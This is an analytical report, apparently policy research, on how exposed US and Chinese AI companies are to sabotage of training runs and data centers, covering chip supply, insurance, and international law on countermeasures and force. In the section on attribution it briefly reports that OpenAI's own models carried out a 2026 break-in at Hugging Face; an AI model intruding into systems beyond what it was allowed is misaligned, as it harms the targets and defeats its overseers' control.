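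A company hit by wiper malware or a missile would need spare computing capacity as well as a backup. Few companies would leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle in case of sabotage, so the most realistic reserve is probably the chips they use to serve customers. If these were suitable and connected closely enough to work together, a company could divert some of them to continue an important training run, though its service would slow and it would lose income.

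Spreading a training run over several sites would make it harder to destroy, but this too conflicts with the draft SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each protected store of weights inside a single facility and use encrypted drives for large transfers between facilities. They acknowledge that this might make training across distant sites infeasible, and they are asking for ideas on how to do it. Until someone finds a way, a company that follows the draft may have to train its most important model in one place.

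## Are private Western AI companies softer targets than their Chinese rivals?

Western AI companies are easier to find than Chinese ones and would lose more in a successful attack, but Chinese companies would probably take longer to replace lost chips. Private ownership explains little of these differences, because China's leading developers are companies too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts seven: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.AI. They differ from OpenAI or Anthropic mainly in how much power their government has over them.

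### Does the Chinese state protect its AI companies?

China's National Intelligence Law obliges organizations to help the country's intelligence services. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that the law applies to AI developers even when they give their models away. It gives the state access to the companies but does not by itself protect them.

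Since 2021 China has had regulations for "critical information infrastructure" that promise state help in defending the most important networks but leave the main responsibility with the operator. The government doesn't publish a full list of the networks they cover, so outsiders can't tell which AI sites qualify. A Chinese standards body wants providers to separate the computers that train models from those that answer users, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). That would make it harder for a hacker who broke into a public chatbot to reach a training run, but it isn't clear how many companies do it.

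The Communist Party has branches inside large private companies, and the state owns small stakes with special rights in some of them, including ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. Officials have mainly used this influence to supervise content. They could also use it to demand better security or stricter vetting of staff, though there is little public evidence that they have.

State oversight can also create weaknesses. Makers of network products must report newly discovered flaws to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, so a spy inside the ministry could learn of flaws before they are fixed. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library.

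Local and national governments have also backed many of the computing sites. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) describes a government-led expansion across the country's regions. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) found that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024. Of the 856 organizations involved, 88 had documented ties to the military, the defense industry or bodies under American sanctions. A site with a military tenant might have better guards, but an enemy would also have more reason to strike it.

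### How secure are Chinese companies in practice?

In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it quickly. An amateur could have found the database, but its exposure is weak evidence of how well DeepSeek protects a training run.

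Government involvement doesn't guarantee competence either. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what appeared to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people. The Shanghai police help enforce China's cybersecurity rules. ByteDance's trouble with its intern in 2024 could have happened in any country.

These cases became public through a researcher, a seller or a lawsuit. A foreign intelligence service that got into Alibaba's training systems would keep quiet, and Alibaba probably would too. Chinese developers also say very little about which attackers they could stop. There is too little evidence to rank the two sides' network security. But none of it suggests that a Chinese company could keep out a top-priority American operation, and the leading Western companies probably couldn't keep out a Chinese operation of the same priority.

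### Which side's sites are easier to find?

American companies reveal far more about their buildings than Chinese companies do. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's public map of American AI data centers gives each site's estimated cost, power and ownership. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. The biggest tenant of China's data centers does not file annual reports with American regulators, and several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares.

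It is easier to hide who uses a building than to hide the building itself. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public sources to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI campus can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI computers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that permits and company publications aren't enough, so even American sites need to be checked with satellite images. China's secrecy would do little to hinder a major power with its own satellites and spies. It might do more to hinder a weaker attacker such as Iran, which apparently struck an Amazon site in Bahrain without being sure what the site was used for.

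Once an attacker has found a site, its ownership doesn't affect how vulnerable it is to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. But China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which deter attacks on their territory better than guards or fences do.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

China's deterrent gives less protection to the computing that its companies rent in other countries. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Malaysian data center, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An attack on such a site would damage a third country's property, and perhaps the work of customers with no connection to China.

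The United States can take this computing away without attacking anything. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that threshold, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

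The rule counts linked sites together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or risk further restrictions. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing export controls.

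The rule's effect is likely to be large. People familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the company's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing entirely. In the lead sum from earlier, b would then be at least six months, without anyone being killed. This is a forecast by unnamed people, and Moonshot may find substitutes. Because the rule is already in force, the United States can no longer hold it in reserve as retaliation. It could only offer to relax the rule or threaten to tighten it.

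Western companies have also put computing where their governments can't easily protect it, as Amazon's losses in the Gulf showed. A Chinese company that rents computing in Malaysia has the same problem, and it also depends on a data center owner that needs an American license.

### Which side loses more when hit?

The largest American sites hold more computing power than any single site in China, so an attacker could destroy more with one strike. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, is the largest AI data center in the world. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's campus, one of China's largest, has about 7% of its computing power. Tao cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. By these estimates, Colossus 2 makes up about three times as large a share of American computing power as Huawei's campus does of China's,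 but this comparison is rough because the estimates are about a year apart.

Even the totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad.

Computing capacity is concentrated on both sides. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI computing that Epoch AI tracked worldwide at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. China's capacity is spread among more than 60 operators, according to Everlyn and colleagues, but one company leases about a fifth of it. A hacker who got into that company's systems might disrupt many data centers at once, whoever owned them.

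Chinese developers have less to lose from the destruction of a finished model. Alibaba's openly released Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times, Fedasiuk reports, so an attacker could never erase every copy. If OpenAI or Anthropic lost every copy of its latest model, its customers would lose the model too, though backups make that unlikely. But releasing weights does not protect a model that is still in training, which is what a state trying to regain its lead would most want to hit.

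The two sides may also have different goals. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while China appears to be in a different race. If so, ruining a country's largest training run would set back American ambitions more than Chinese ones. An attack that ruined an American run or knocked American models offline might also set back Chinese developers that train on those models' outputs, a practice known as distillation. The Business Times reports that Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is late partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation.

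American shareholders stand to lose more too. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis that may be too favorable to the sector, values China's specialist AI laboratories at about $160 billion combined. Amazon alone has committed more than that to capital spending in 2026. China is also exposed through the listed shares of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, but its state funds have bought stocks to steady the market in earlier crises. A fall in share prices makes it more expensive for a company to raise money to replace destroyed chips.

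### Which side recovers more slowly?

China can rebuild a data center quickly, but replacing its chips would take much longer. Everlyn and colleagues mention a Chinese construction pace of 100 megawatts in 12 months. Export controls restrict China's access to Nvidia's best chips, so it depends increasingly on Huawei's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. At that rate, Huawei would need about two years to match one month of Nvidia's output.

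Chinese sites are smaller, which reduces this difference but does not remove it. If a campus like Huawei's has 7% as much computing power as Colossus 2, but its supplier produces only 4% as much per year as Nvidia, replacing the campus takes about 1.75 times as large a share of its supplier's annual output as replacing Colossus 2 takes of Nvidia's.

Huawei has no obvious reserve of AI chips. It has shelved plans to sell them worldwide because demand in China exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Its main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggled processors might help one company rebuild,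 but Epoch doubts that smuggling could bring in the millions of chips China would need to close most of the gap.

An American company would also have to wait for new chips, but it could rent computing power in the meantime. The new export rule may have made renting easier, because some Asian data center operators are now looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

Neither money nor clever engineering can always make up for a lack of chips, but engineering can help. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in November and says a new design lets the model match others three to four times its size. A developer that gets more out of each chip loses less time when it has fewer of them.

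### Who has to defend a private data center?

The owner of an American data center pays for its guards, fences and network security. The police and the FBI investigate attacks. The armed forces defend the country's airspace, but no law requires them to station air defenses at a commercial building. A company that shot down a drone itself could be committing a serious crime, because federal law treats drones as aircraft.

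The US government still hasn't said how it would respond to a state that sabotaged an AI company, and according to *AI Security Priorities*, no office is responsible for producing such a policy. The experts consulted for that paper ranked a national deterrence strategy as their most important proposal. Several of the authors work for a security company that could profit from other recommendations in the paper, but it has much less to gain from this one.

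China's position is not much clearer to outsiders, but its government has more power to give orders. It could assign police to a laboratory or make a company move its most important work to a guarded site. An American administration would probably have to negotiate, pay or ask Congress for new powers.

### Hacking back and spending too little

An American laboratory can block an intruder and clean up its own network, but it generally can't legally break into the intruder's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes unauthorized access a crime and has no exception for victims. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let some companies pursue hackers outside their own networks, but neither passed. The White House's March 2026 strategy encourages companies to disrupt their adversaries' networks, but a strategy document can't change criminal law.

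The restriction on unauthorized hacking makes a company a weaker opponent, though it probably also prevents some mistakes. Attackers often work through innocent people's computers, and a laboratory would usually know less than an intelligence agency about who was behind an attack. China also forbids unauthorized hacking, but its government can still use private companies for the work, as security researchers suspect it did with Boyusec.

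Private owners also tend to spend less on security than their country would want. Suppose that better protection costs a company $300 million and lowers the chance of losing a training cluster by five percentage points. If the loss would cost the company $4 billion, the protection is worth only $200 million to it, so the company doesn't buy it. If the same loss would cost customers and the rest of the country another $10 billion, the protection is worth $700 million in total. These figures are invented, but *AI Security Priorities* makes the same point when it calls for public funding of security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially.

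Chinese companies also have this incentive. The Business Times describes low development costs as one of their main advantages over American rivals, and security is an obvious place to save money, but Beijing can order them to spend more on it.

### Would insurance pay?

NotPetya, the Russian malware of 2017, led to the best-known disputes over insurance for a state cyberattack. Mondelez claimed more than $100 million from its insurer, Zurich, under a property policy. Zurich refused to pay, citing an exclusion for a "hostile or warlike action" by a government. They settled in 2022 without disclosing the terms.

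The drug maker Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion, and its insurers relied on a similar exclusion. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023 that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a company far from any military conflict. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, so no higher court has ruled on the question. The appeals court's ruling also depended on the exclusion's old wording.

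Insurers have since rewritten many of their policies. In 2023 Lloyd's of London began requiring stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. One ruined training run probably wouldn't do that, unless the government had come to rely on the model. *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, warns that some insurers may also refuse to pay for attacks by suspected state proxies even when nobody has proved the state's involvement. The firm, which advises businesses that buy insurance, stresses that each case will depend on the policy's wording.

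These exclusions can put a company at odds with its own government. An official accusation against a foreign state may help to justify retaliation, but it also gives the insurer a better argument for refusing to pay, so the company might prefer the culprit to remain unknown.

Insurance coverage for a missile strike is less uncertain, because ordinary property policies usually exclude war. Owners can buy separate cover for political violence, within limits. Willis, a broker, said in July that the market could offer up to $15 billion of cover for a large data center, according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). That is well below the cost of a one-gigawatt site and its chips.

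Insurers also worry about losing several sites at once. In *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*, Rosanes (2026) reports that research by another broker, Howden, found that war and weather risks cluster in ways that individual policies miss. Global Reinsurance adds that the same buildings can expose property, cyber and terrorism insurers at the same time. After a large attack, cover would probably become more expensive for every data center, including those that weren't attacked.

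### Who pays for the customers' losses?

Customers would probably bear most of their own losses. Cloud contracts commonly excuse the provider when war causes an outage, and for other outages offer credits against future bills, which may be worth far less than the lost business. Yandex added a similar protection after the first Ukrainian strikes.

A customer's own insurance may not help much. Many policies pay for lost business only after physical damage to the customer's property, so they wouldn't cover a shop that can't take payments because of a fire at a distant data center. Some companies buy cover for failures at their suppliers, but McGuireWoods expects disputes over how directly a customer must depend on a supplier for such a policy to apply. Wood (2026), in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, finds that three regulators have given three different answers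 on the matter, and none has said who pays when a facility goes offline.

This arrangement weakens the owner's incentive to protect the site, because much of the damage falls on other people. Large customers can demand better security or split their work among providers, but small ones usually have to accept the standard contract.

### The case that private companies are tougher

Private companies also have reasons to spread their capacity. They build wherever they can get power and land, and they lose customers if a single failure shuts everything down. Rosanes cites figures from the insurer FM showing that 64% of American data center capacity under construction is outside traditional hubs such as Northern Virginia. Most of Amazon's affected customers in the Gulf moved elsewhere after the Iranian strikes.

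Competition also gives laboratories a reserve, because one that lost its main site could rent from several of the five big owners, some of which would want the business. In a state-run system, a single bad decision about where to build could put every project at risk.

This is a fair description of ordinary cloud services but a less convincing one of frontier training. An online shop can move to another region in hours, whereas a training run may need tens of thousands of closely connected chips, which few landlords have idle. China's capacity is also spread over more than 1,000 facilities. And Yandex is a private company with several sites, yet it can't easily replace its American chips. Access to money and chips, not private ownership, best explains faster recovery in the West.

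A government with strong powers might restore one important project faster by taking chips from less important ones. Putin's decree on reserving data center capacity does this for Russian ministries. An American president could try something similar under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to fill urgent orders first, but the affected companies might challenge it in court.

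### A judgment on each dimension

| Dimension | What it affects | More exposed side | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness about sites | Ease of hitting | Western | High, but matters little against a major power |
| Network security | Ease of hitting | Unclear | Low |
| State protection | Ease of hitting | Western, slightly | Low |
| Computing rented abroad | Ease of hitting | Chinese | High for legal restrictions, low for physical attack |
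| Concentration in large sites | Size of the loss | Western | Moderate |
| Released weights | Size of the loss | Western | High for finished models only |
| Stock market exposure | Size of the loss | Western | Moderate |
| Replacing chips | Speed of recovery | Chinese | High |

American AI companies would be tempting targets if China wanted to punish the United States for sabotage, because they are conspicuous, valuable and important to investors. But attacking them would be a much less attractive way to regain a lost lead, because they could replace chips and rent computing capacity more easily than their Chinese rivals. The United States would gain a longer delay from destroying Chinese chips, but it can already cause some of that delay by refusing export licenses.

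## What does international law let a sabotaged state do in return outside war?

A sabotaged state may always respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips. To do something normally unlawful, such as disabling a data center in the attacking state, it will usually have to justify the act as a countermeasure. The conditions for countermeasures almost certainly rule out destroying the data center but might allow temporarily shutting it down.

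The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, listed these conditions in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states because they follow it as law. Under Article 22, a valid countermeasure isn't wrongful, and Articles 49 to 54 define what is valid. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that later practice and court rulings have added little detail. A legal adviser in state A would therefore rely heavily on two older disputes, one over flights to Paris and one over a dam on the Danube.

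### Did B break a rule?

A sabotaged state can take countermeasures only if the attacking state has already breached an obligation to it. No treaty specifically forbids ruining another country's training run, so the sabotaged state's lawyers would have to rely on more general rules.

The rule of non-intervention forbids one state from coercing another over matters that the other may decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. B would clearly have broken this rule if it had threatened to ruin A's training runs one after another until A agreed to limit its AI program. But in the hypothetical case, B made no demand and may only have wanted to slow a competitor. Britain's attorney general argued in 2022 that coercion can also mean depriving a state of control over such matters, and gave economic stability as an example. The loss of one company's training run would probably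 not deprive A of such control, unless A's government depended on the model.

A can also argue that B violated its sovereignty by interfering with computers on A's territory. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break or only a principle behind other rules. Britain has said since 2018 that there is no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. France, Germany and most other governments with detailed published positions think there is one, though they disagree about how much harm a violation requires. The African Union's 2024 common position is among the strictest and treats any unauthorized access by a foreign state as unlawful.

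The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by a group of international lawyers, treats sovereignty as a binding rule. Its experts agreed that a cyber operation breaks the rule if it causes physical damage or forces the owner to replace parts. They couldn't agree on whether operations that only alter or delete data also break it. That disagreement covers a ruined training run, because B altered only data and every chip still works.

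Under the British view, if corrupting a training run breaks no rule, A has no right to take countermeasures, but it also wouldn't need that right to corrupt one of B's runs. The French view would better suit a government that wants to condemn B in public.

Espionage is an even weaker basis for countermeasures. The Tallinn experts thought peacetime spying by computer isn't unlawful in itself, although the way a state does it may be unlawful. If B only copied A's model weights, or if A caught the intruder before any damage, A might have no wrongful act to respond to.

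Fear of future sabotage isn't enough either. In a statement reproduced by the cyber defense center CCDCOE, one government argues that the law of state responsibility can't justify planting "logic bombs" (dormant destructive code) in another state's networks before that state has done anything wrong. For the same reason, that law wouldn't justify the preventive sabotage in MAIM.

### Can A prove that the state did it?

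If B's soldiers or intelligence officers corrupted the training run, B is responsible even if they exceeded their orders (Articles 4 and 7). If private hackers did it, B is responsible mainly if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), or if it later adopted their act as its own (Article 11).

The articles set no standard of proof. International courts tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence", which according to CCDCOE means showing that a claim is substantially more likely than not to be true. Britain and the United States say they have no legal duty to publish their evidence. On that view, A could withhold its evidence to protect its spies.

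But A acts at its own risk. If it blames the wrong state, its reply becomes a wrongful act, and the Commission rejected honest mistake as an excuse. If a government had blamed a rival for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and disabled one of that rival's data centers, it would have owed compensation once OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible.

### Is A seeking compliance or revenge?

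Under Article 49, A may take countermeasures only to make B meet its obligations, which are to stop the wrongful act and repair the harm. A may not use them to punish B or regain a lead. In the earlier calculation of the lead, A's government wanted to make b, the delay it inflicts on B, as large as possible. If that calculation appeared in the planning papers, it would suggest that A's aim was unlawful.

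The tribunal in the *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement*, a dispute about flights to Paris, said countermeasures aim to restore equality between the parties. It meant equality in their bargaining positions, and it wanted countermeasures to encourage negotiation. A sabotaged state might cite the case to justify permanently damaging a competitor in return for its own losses, but the tribunal didn't suggest that a state may do this.

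B may have finished the sabotage by the time A discovers it. But Britain holds, according to CCDCOE, that a series of brief cyber operations can together amount to one wrongful act. A could also use countermeasures to seek reparation for a single finished act, because the Commission did not want a state to escape them simply by stopping.

So A needs a demand that B can satisfy. B can't give back the lost months, but it could pay for them, including any lost profits that A can establish (Article 36). B could also promise not to repeat the sabotage and tell the company what it altered, which would help engineers find the last sound snapshot. Once B meets its obligations, Article 53 requires A to end its countermeasures.

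### How severe may the reply be?

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights involved. The two leading cases show how much latitude this standard leaves.

In 1978 France refused to let the American airline Pan Am move passengers to a smaller plane in London on flights from the west coast of the United States to Paris. Pan Am flew anyway, and the French police intervened. The United States then ordered the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles, which would cost the airline more than Pan Am stood to lose. An arbitration tribunal still did not find the order clearly disproportionate, because the dispute also raised a question of principle about air travel. One arbitrator had serious doubts about that finding.

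The ICJ, the UN's main court, was stricter in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case of 1997. Hungary had abandoned its share of a joint dam project, so Czechoslovakia went ahead alone and diverted 80% to 90% of the Danube's water before returning it to the river. The court agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work. But it found the diversion disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river and continued to affect the local ecology. Vereshchetin (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin*, considered the diversion a lawful countermeasure for as long as Hungary kept violating the treaty.

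The flights case helps A, because A could count not only the company's losses but also the principle that states shouldn't sabotage one another's research. The Danube case limits that argument, because if B's data center also supports hospitals and payments, A would be interfering with people whose rights have nothing to do with the sabotage. Article 50 separately forbids countermeasures that affect basic human rights.

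A doesn't have to reply in kind. But the Commission observed that a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation the other state broke, or a closely related one. This makes an attack on an AI data center somewhat easier to justify legally than an equally harmful attack on a bank.

### Notice, reversibility and force

Before acting, A must call on B to stop and repair the harm, tell B that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate (Article 52). A may skip the notice and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights. The Commission had in mind a state that might quickly withdraw its money from foreign banks to avoid a freeze. A could argue that if it announced a cyber operation, B's engineers would close off A's access just as quickly. But this exception doesn't remove the duty to make the initial demand, which might itself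 alert them.

A would also have to suspend its countermeasures if B had stopped the sabotage and the dispute was before a court with power to bind both sides. A dispute between the United States and China is unlikely to reach such a court, since neither accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction.

The reply must be reversible as far as possible. The ICJ didn't decide this point in the Danube case, because it had already found the diversion disproportionate. But the Commission thought that irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

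The judges gave states some freedom to prepare. They found that Czechoslovakia was entitled to build the diversion works on its own territory, because it could still have abandoned them if the two countries had reached an agreement. A could likewise develop a cyber tool at home while it negotiated, but installing it in B's networks would be different.

Finally, Article 50 rules out force. A minority of the Tallinn experts would allow a forcible countermeasure against a use of force too minor to justify self-defense. That probably wouldn't help A, because B's sabotage damaged nothing physical and most governments wouldn't call it force.

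### What if the data center belongs to a private company?

A may take countermeasures only against B, the responsible state, but they may still hurt companies. If A suspends a trade agreement with B, some of B's businesses will lose customers. The Commission accepted that some might even go bankrupt, because nobody can entirely avoid such side effects.

Shutting down a company's data center is harder to justify, because A would be harming the company in order to put pressure on B. A's best argument is that it would be suspending its duty to respect B's sovereignty, a duty it owes to B, not to the company. The American measure in 1978 also targeted an airline, Air France, directly. The tribunal observed that airlines are legally separate from their governments but depend on them in many ways and often work closely with them. The comparison is imperfect, because Air France could fly to Los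 Angeles only by agreement between the two governments, whereas B's company owns its servers.

Denmark accepts that a state may in some circumstances act against a private party as part of a countermeasure. A would have a stronger legal case if it could explain how the shutdown would make B's government comply. If A chose a company with no influence over B, the shutdown would look more like punishment.

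Some companies also have treaty rights of their own. Three tribunals considered a Mexican tax on drinks sweetened with corn syrup, which Mexico defended as a countermeasure in a sugar dispute with the United States. Two held that Mexico could not suspend American investors' rights under the North American Free Trade Agreement. The third accepted the defense in principle but found that Mexico hadn't met the conditions. A could face similar claims if it seized property that B's company owned in A and an investment treaty applied.

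### What if it stands in a third country?

Suppose B's company rents its chips in Malaysia. Even a countermeasure that was lawful against B wouldn't excuse A's breach of Malaysia's sovereignty. Malaysia could demand compensation and might take countermeasures of its own.

A could act with Malaysia's consent (Article 20). It might instead argue that Malaysia had failed in a duty to stop B from using its territory to harm others. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* notes that Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada have described this as a voluntary norm rather than a binding duty. In any case, Malaysia would have done nothing wrong by hosting a company's AI research if B launched the sabotage from elsewhere. A's simplest option would be to stop supplying the site with chips.

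### Retorsion and the plea of necessity

Almost none of these tests apply to retorsion. A can refuse visas, end aid or stop buying from B's AI companies without proving that B broke the law, and it may do so purely to punish, as long as it doesn't break its own obligations. Freezing the money of B's central bank might break several of those obligations, so A would need to justify that as a countermeasure.

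Necessity is the plea that a state broke a rule because it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril (Article 25). It may appeal to a government that can't prove who attacked it, because it doesn't require an earlier wrong by anyone. In 1967 Britain bombed a wrecked Liberian tanker, the Torrey Canyon, to burn oil that threatened its coast. Britain offered no legal justification, but no government protested, and the Commission cites the case as an example of necessity.

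Necessity might help A if malicious code running on a server in B were still corrupting A's systems and B did nothing. A could then argue that switching off the server was the only way to stop the corruption. Once A's training run has failed, though, striking B's data center wouldn't prevent that harm.

A might claim instead that the peril is the powerful AI system that B will build unless stopped. The Commission allows some scientific uncertainty, and the ICJ has accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. But fear of a possible peril isn't enough, and AI experts disagree about when such a system will arrive and what it would do. A would also have to show that negotiation, better security and export controls couldn't protect it. Even if the plea succeeded, A might owe compensation for the damage (Article 27).

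### Can A's allies join in?

In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued that states that hadn't suffered a cyberattack could take countermeasures to support one that had. Schmitt and Watts (2021), in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures*, think governments should take this view seriously. A small country may lack the skills to respond effectively on its own.

France rejected collective countermeasures the same year. The legal scholar Delerue finds that only six governments clearly support them in some form: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. The United States and Britain are not among them. Denmark considers the question unsettled but sees a possible case for joint action when a state breaks an obligation it owes to the whole international community.

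The Commission left the matter open in Article 54, after finding few examples and no clearly recognized right. Most of its examples involved an invasion or grave abuses, such as Iraq's occupation of Kuwait and apartheid in South Africa. A ruined training run would be a weak case for extending the law, because it mainly concerns A, while those wrongs concern every state.

Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, takes the middle position that uninjured states may not take countermeasures of their own but may help with A's if the help breaks no other rule. An ally could share intelligence about B's networks, for instance, but it would be taking a risk, because Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another commit a wrongful act. *Countermeasures of Others* notes that the proposal to transfer seized Russian assets to Ukraine raises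 similar questions.

Retorsion is much simpler for allies than countermeasures are. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, the victim asks its allies to jointly accuse the attacker, impose travel bans and take countermeasures. The allies could usually do the first two even if they had not been injured themselves.

### Sanctions, a shutdown or destruction?

The table applies the tests to three possible replies, assuming that A has good evidence against B and that corrupting the training run violated A's sovereignty.

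| Test | Sanctions | Temporary shutdown of B's data center | Permanent destruction of its hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier wrong by B | Needed only if the sanctions break an obligation | Needed | Needed, but not enough |
| Proof of B's responsibility | Same | Needed | Needed |
| Permitted aim | Any, if retorsion | Yes, if tied to a demand | Doubtful; looks like punishment |
| Proportionate | No such test for retorsion | Depends on its length and who uses the site | Probably not |
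| Demand and notice | Not needed for retorsion | Demand needed; Britain disputes the notice rule | Needed, but wouldn't make it lawful |
| Reversible | Usually | Mostly | No |
| Short of force | Yes | Probably | Almost certainly not |
| Likely result | Lawful | Arguable | Unlawful as a countermeasure |

Most sanctions on B's AI companies would be retorsion. If A raised tariffs above the limits it had accepted at the World Trade Organization, it couldn't simply call the increase a countermeasure, because members have agreed to use the organization's own procedures. A would more likely invoke the exception for national security. Western countries' right to invoke such an exception was already disputed in 1982, when they banned Argentine imports during the Falklands conflict.

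Before the shutdown, A might demand compensation and a promise not to repeat the sabotage, and give B two weeks to reply. It could then disable the training cluster until B complied. If B's sabotage cost A's company six months, shutting down a similar cluster for a few weeks would be fairly easy to defend, but much harder if the same computers served millions of customers. B couldn't recover the lost weeks, but the Commission accepted that a state can't always reverse every effect of its response. A would have to be able to restore the site, so a wiper would be a poor choice.

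A shutdown without physical damage is probably not force, although the Netherlands has said that very serious economic harm might qualify. Destroying the chips probably would be force, even if A did it by hacking, since the Tallinn experts regarded Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's centrifuges, as a use of force. To justify destroying B's hardware, A would have to claim self-defense, which is allowed only in response to an armed attack.

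### Can A retaliate in secret?

Secret retaliation conflicts most obviously with the duty to give notice. Britain denies that a state must always give notice, partly because a warning could expose sensitive capabilities. If Britain is right, A could lawfully disable the data center without warning.

But A would still need to be trying to make B comply. If B mistakes the shutdown for an ordinary fault, the shutdown will give it no reason to pay compensation for the sabotage. Even if B guesses that A was responsible, it may not know what A wants or how to end the shutdown. The main exception would be an operation that cut off B's access while B was still corrupting A's systems, because this could stop the harm whether or not B knew who had done it.

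Article 52 requires A to notify B, the responsible state, but A can still keep its reply from the public. It could deliver its demand privately to B's ambassador, which might let B back down without publicly admitting that it had sabotaged anything.

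## When does international law allow force against a data center?

Force against a data center is almost never lawful in peacetime, but it can be lawful in wartime if the particular building helps the enemy's armed forces. The UN Charter governs whether state A may use force against state B, and the law of armed conflict governs what A may hit once fighting starts. A missile strike on B's data center would have to satisfy both, because the strike would probably start an armed conflict.

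Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that the rules on targets apply equally to the aggressor and the victim. Iran's complaint that the United States and Israel attacked it first therefore doesn't settle whether Amazon's buildings were lawful targets.

### What counts as an armed attack?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Security Council can authorize force, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto that. A state that wants to strike a data center would therefore have to rely on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs."

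The ICJ set a high threshold for an armed attack in its Nicaragua judgment of 1986. The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbors and supported rebels there, and said it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels Nicaragua had allegedly armed. The court held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their "scale and effects," are armed attacks. Sending armed bands across a border could qualify, but supplying rebels with weapons did not. Under the judgment, a state can suffer unlawful force without gaining a right to use force in return, a position the United States has never accepted.

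Most governments that have published a view apply the same test to cyber operations, comparing their effects with those of a physical attack, but they disagree about which effects count.

| Government | What may justify self-defense | Would one ruined training run qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2012) | Any unlawful use of force, such as an operation that causes death, injury or significant destruction | Probably not |
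| Britain (2018) | Death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack | No |
| France (2019) | Substantial loss of life, or considerable physical or economic damage | Only if the economic damage was enormous |
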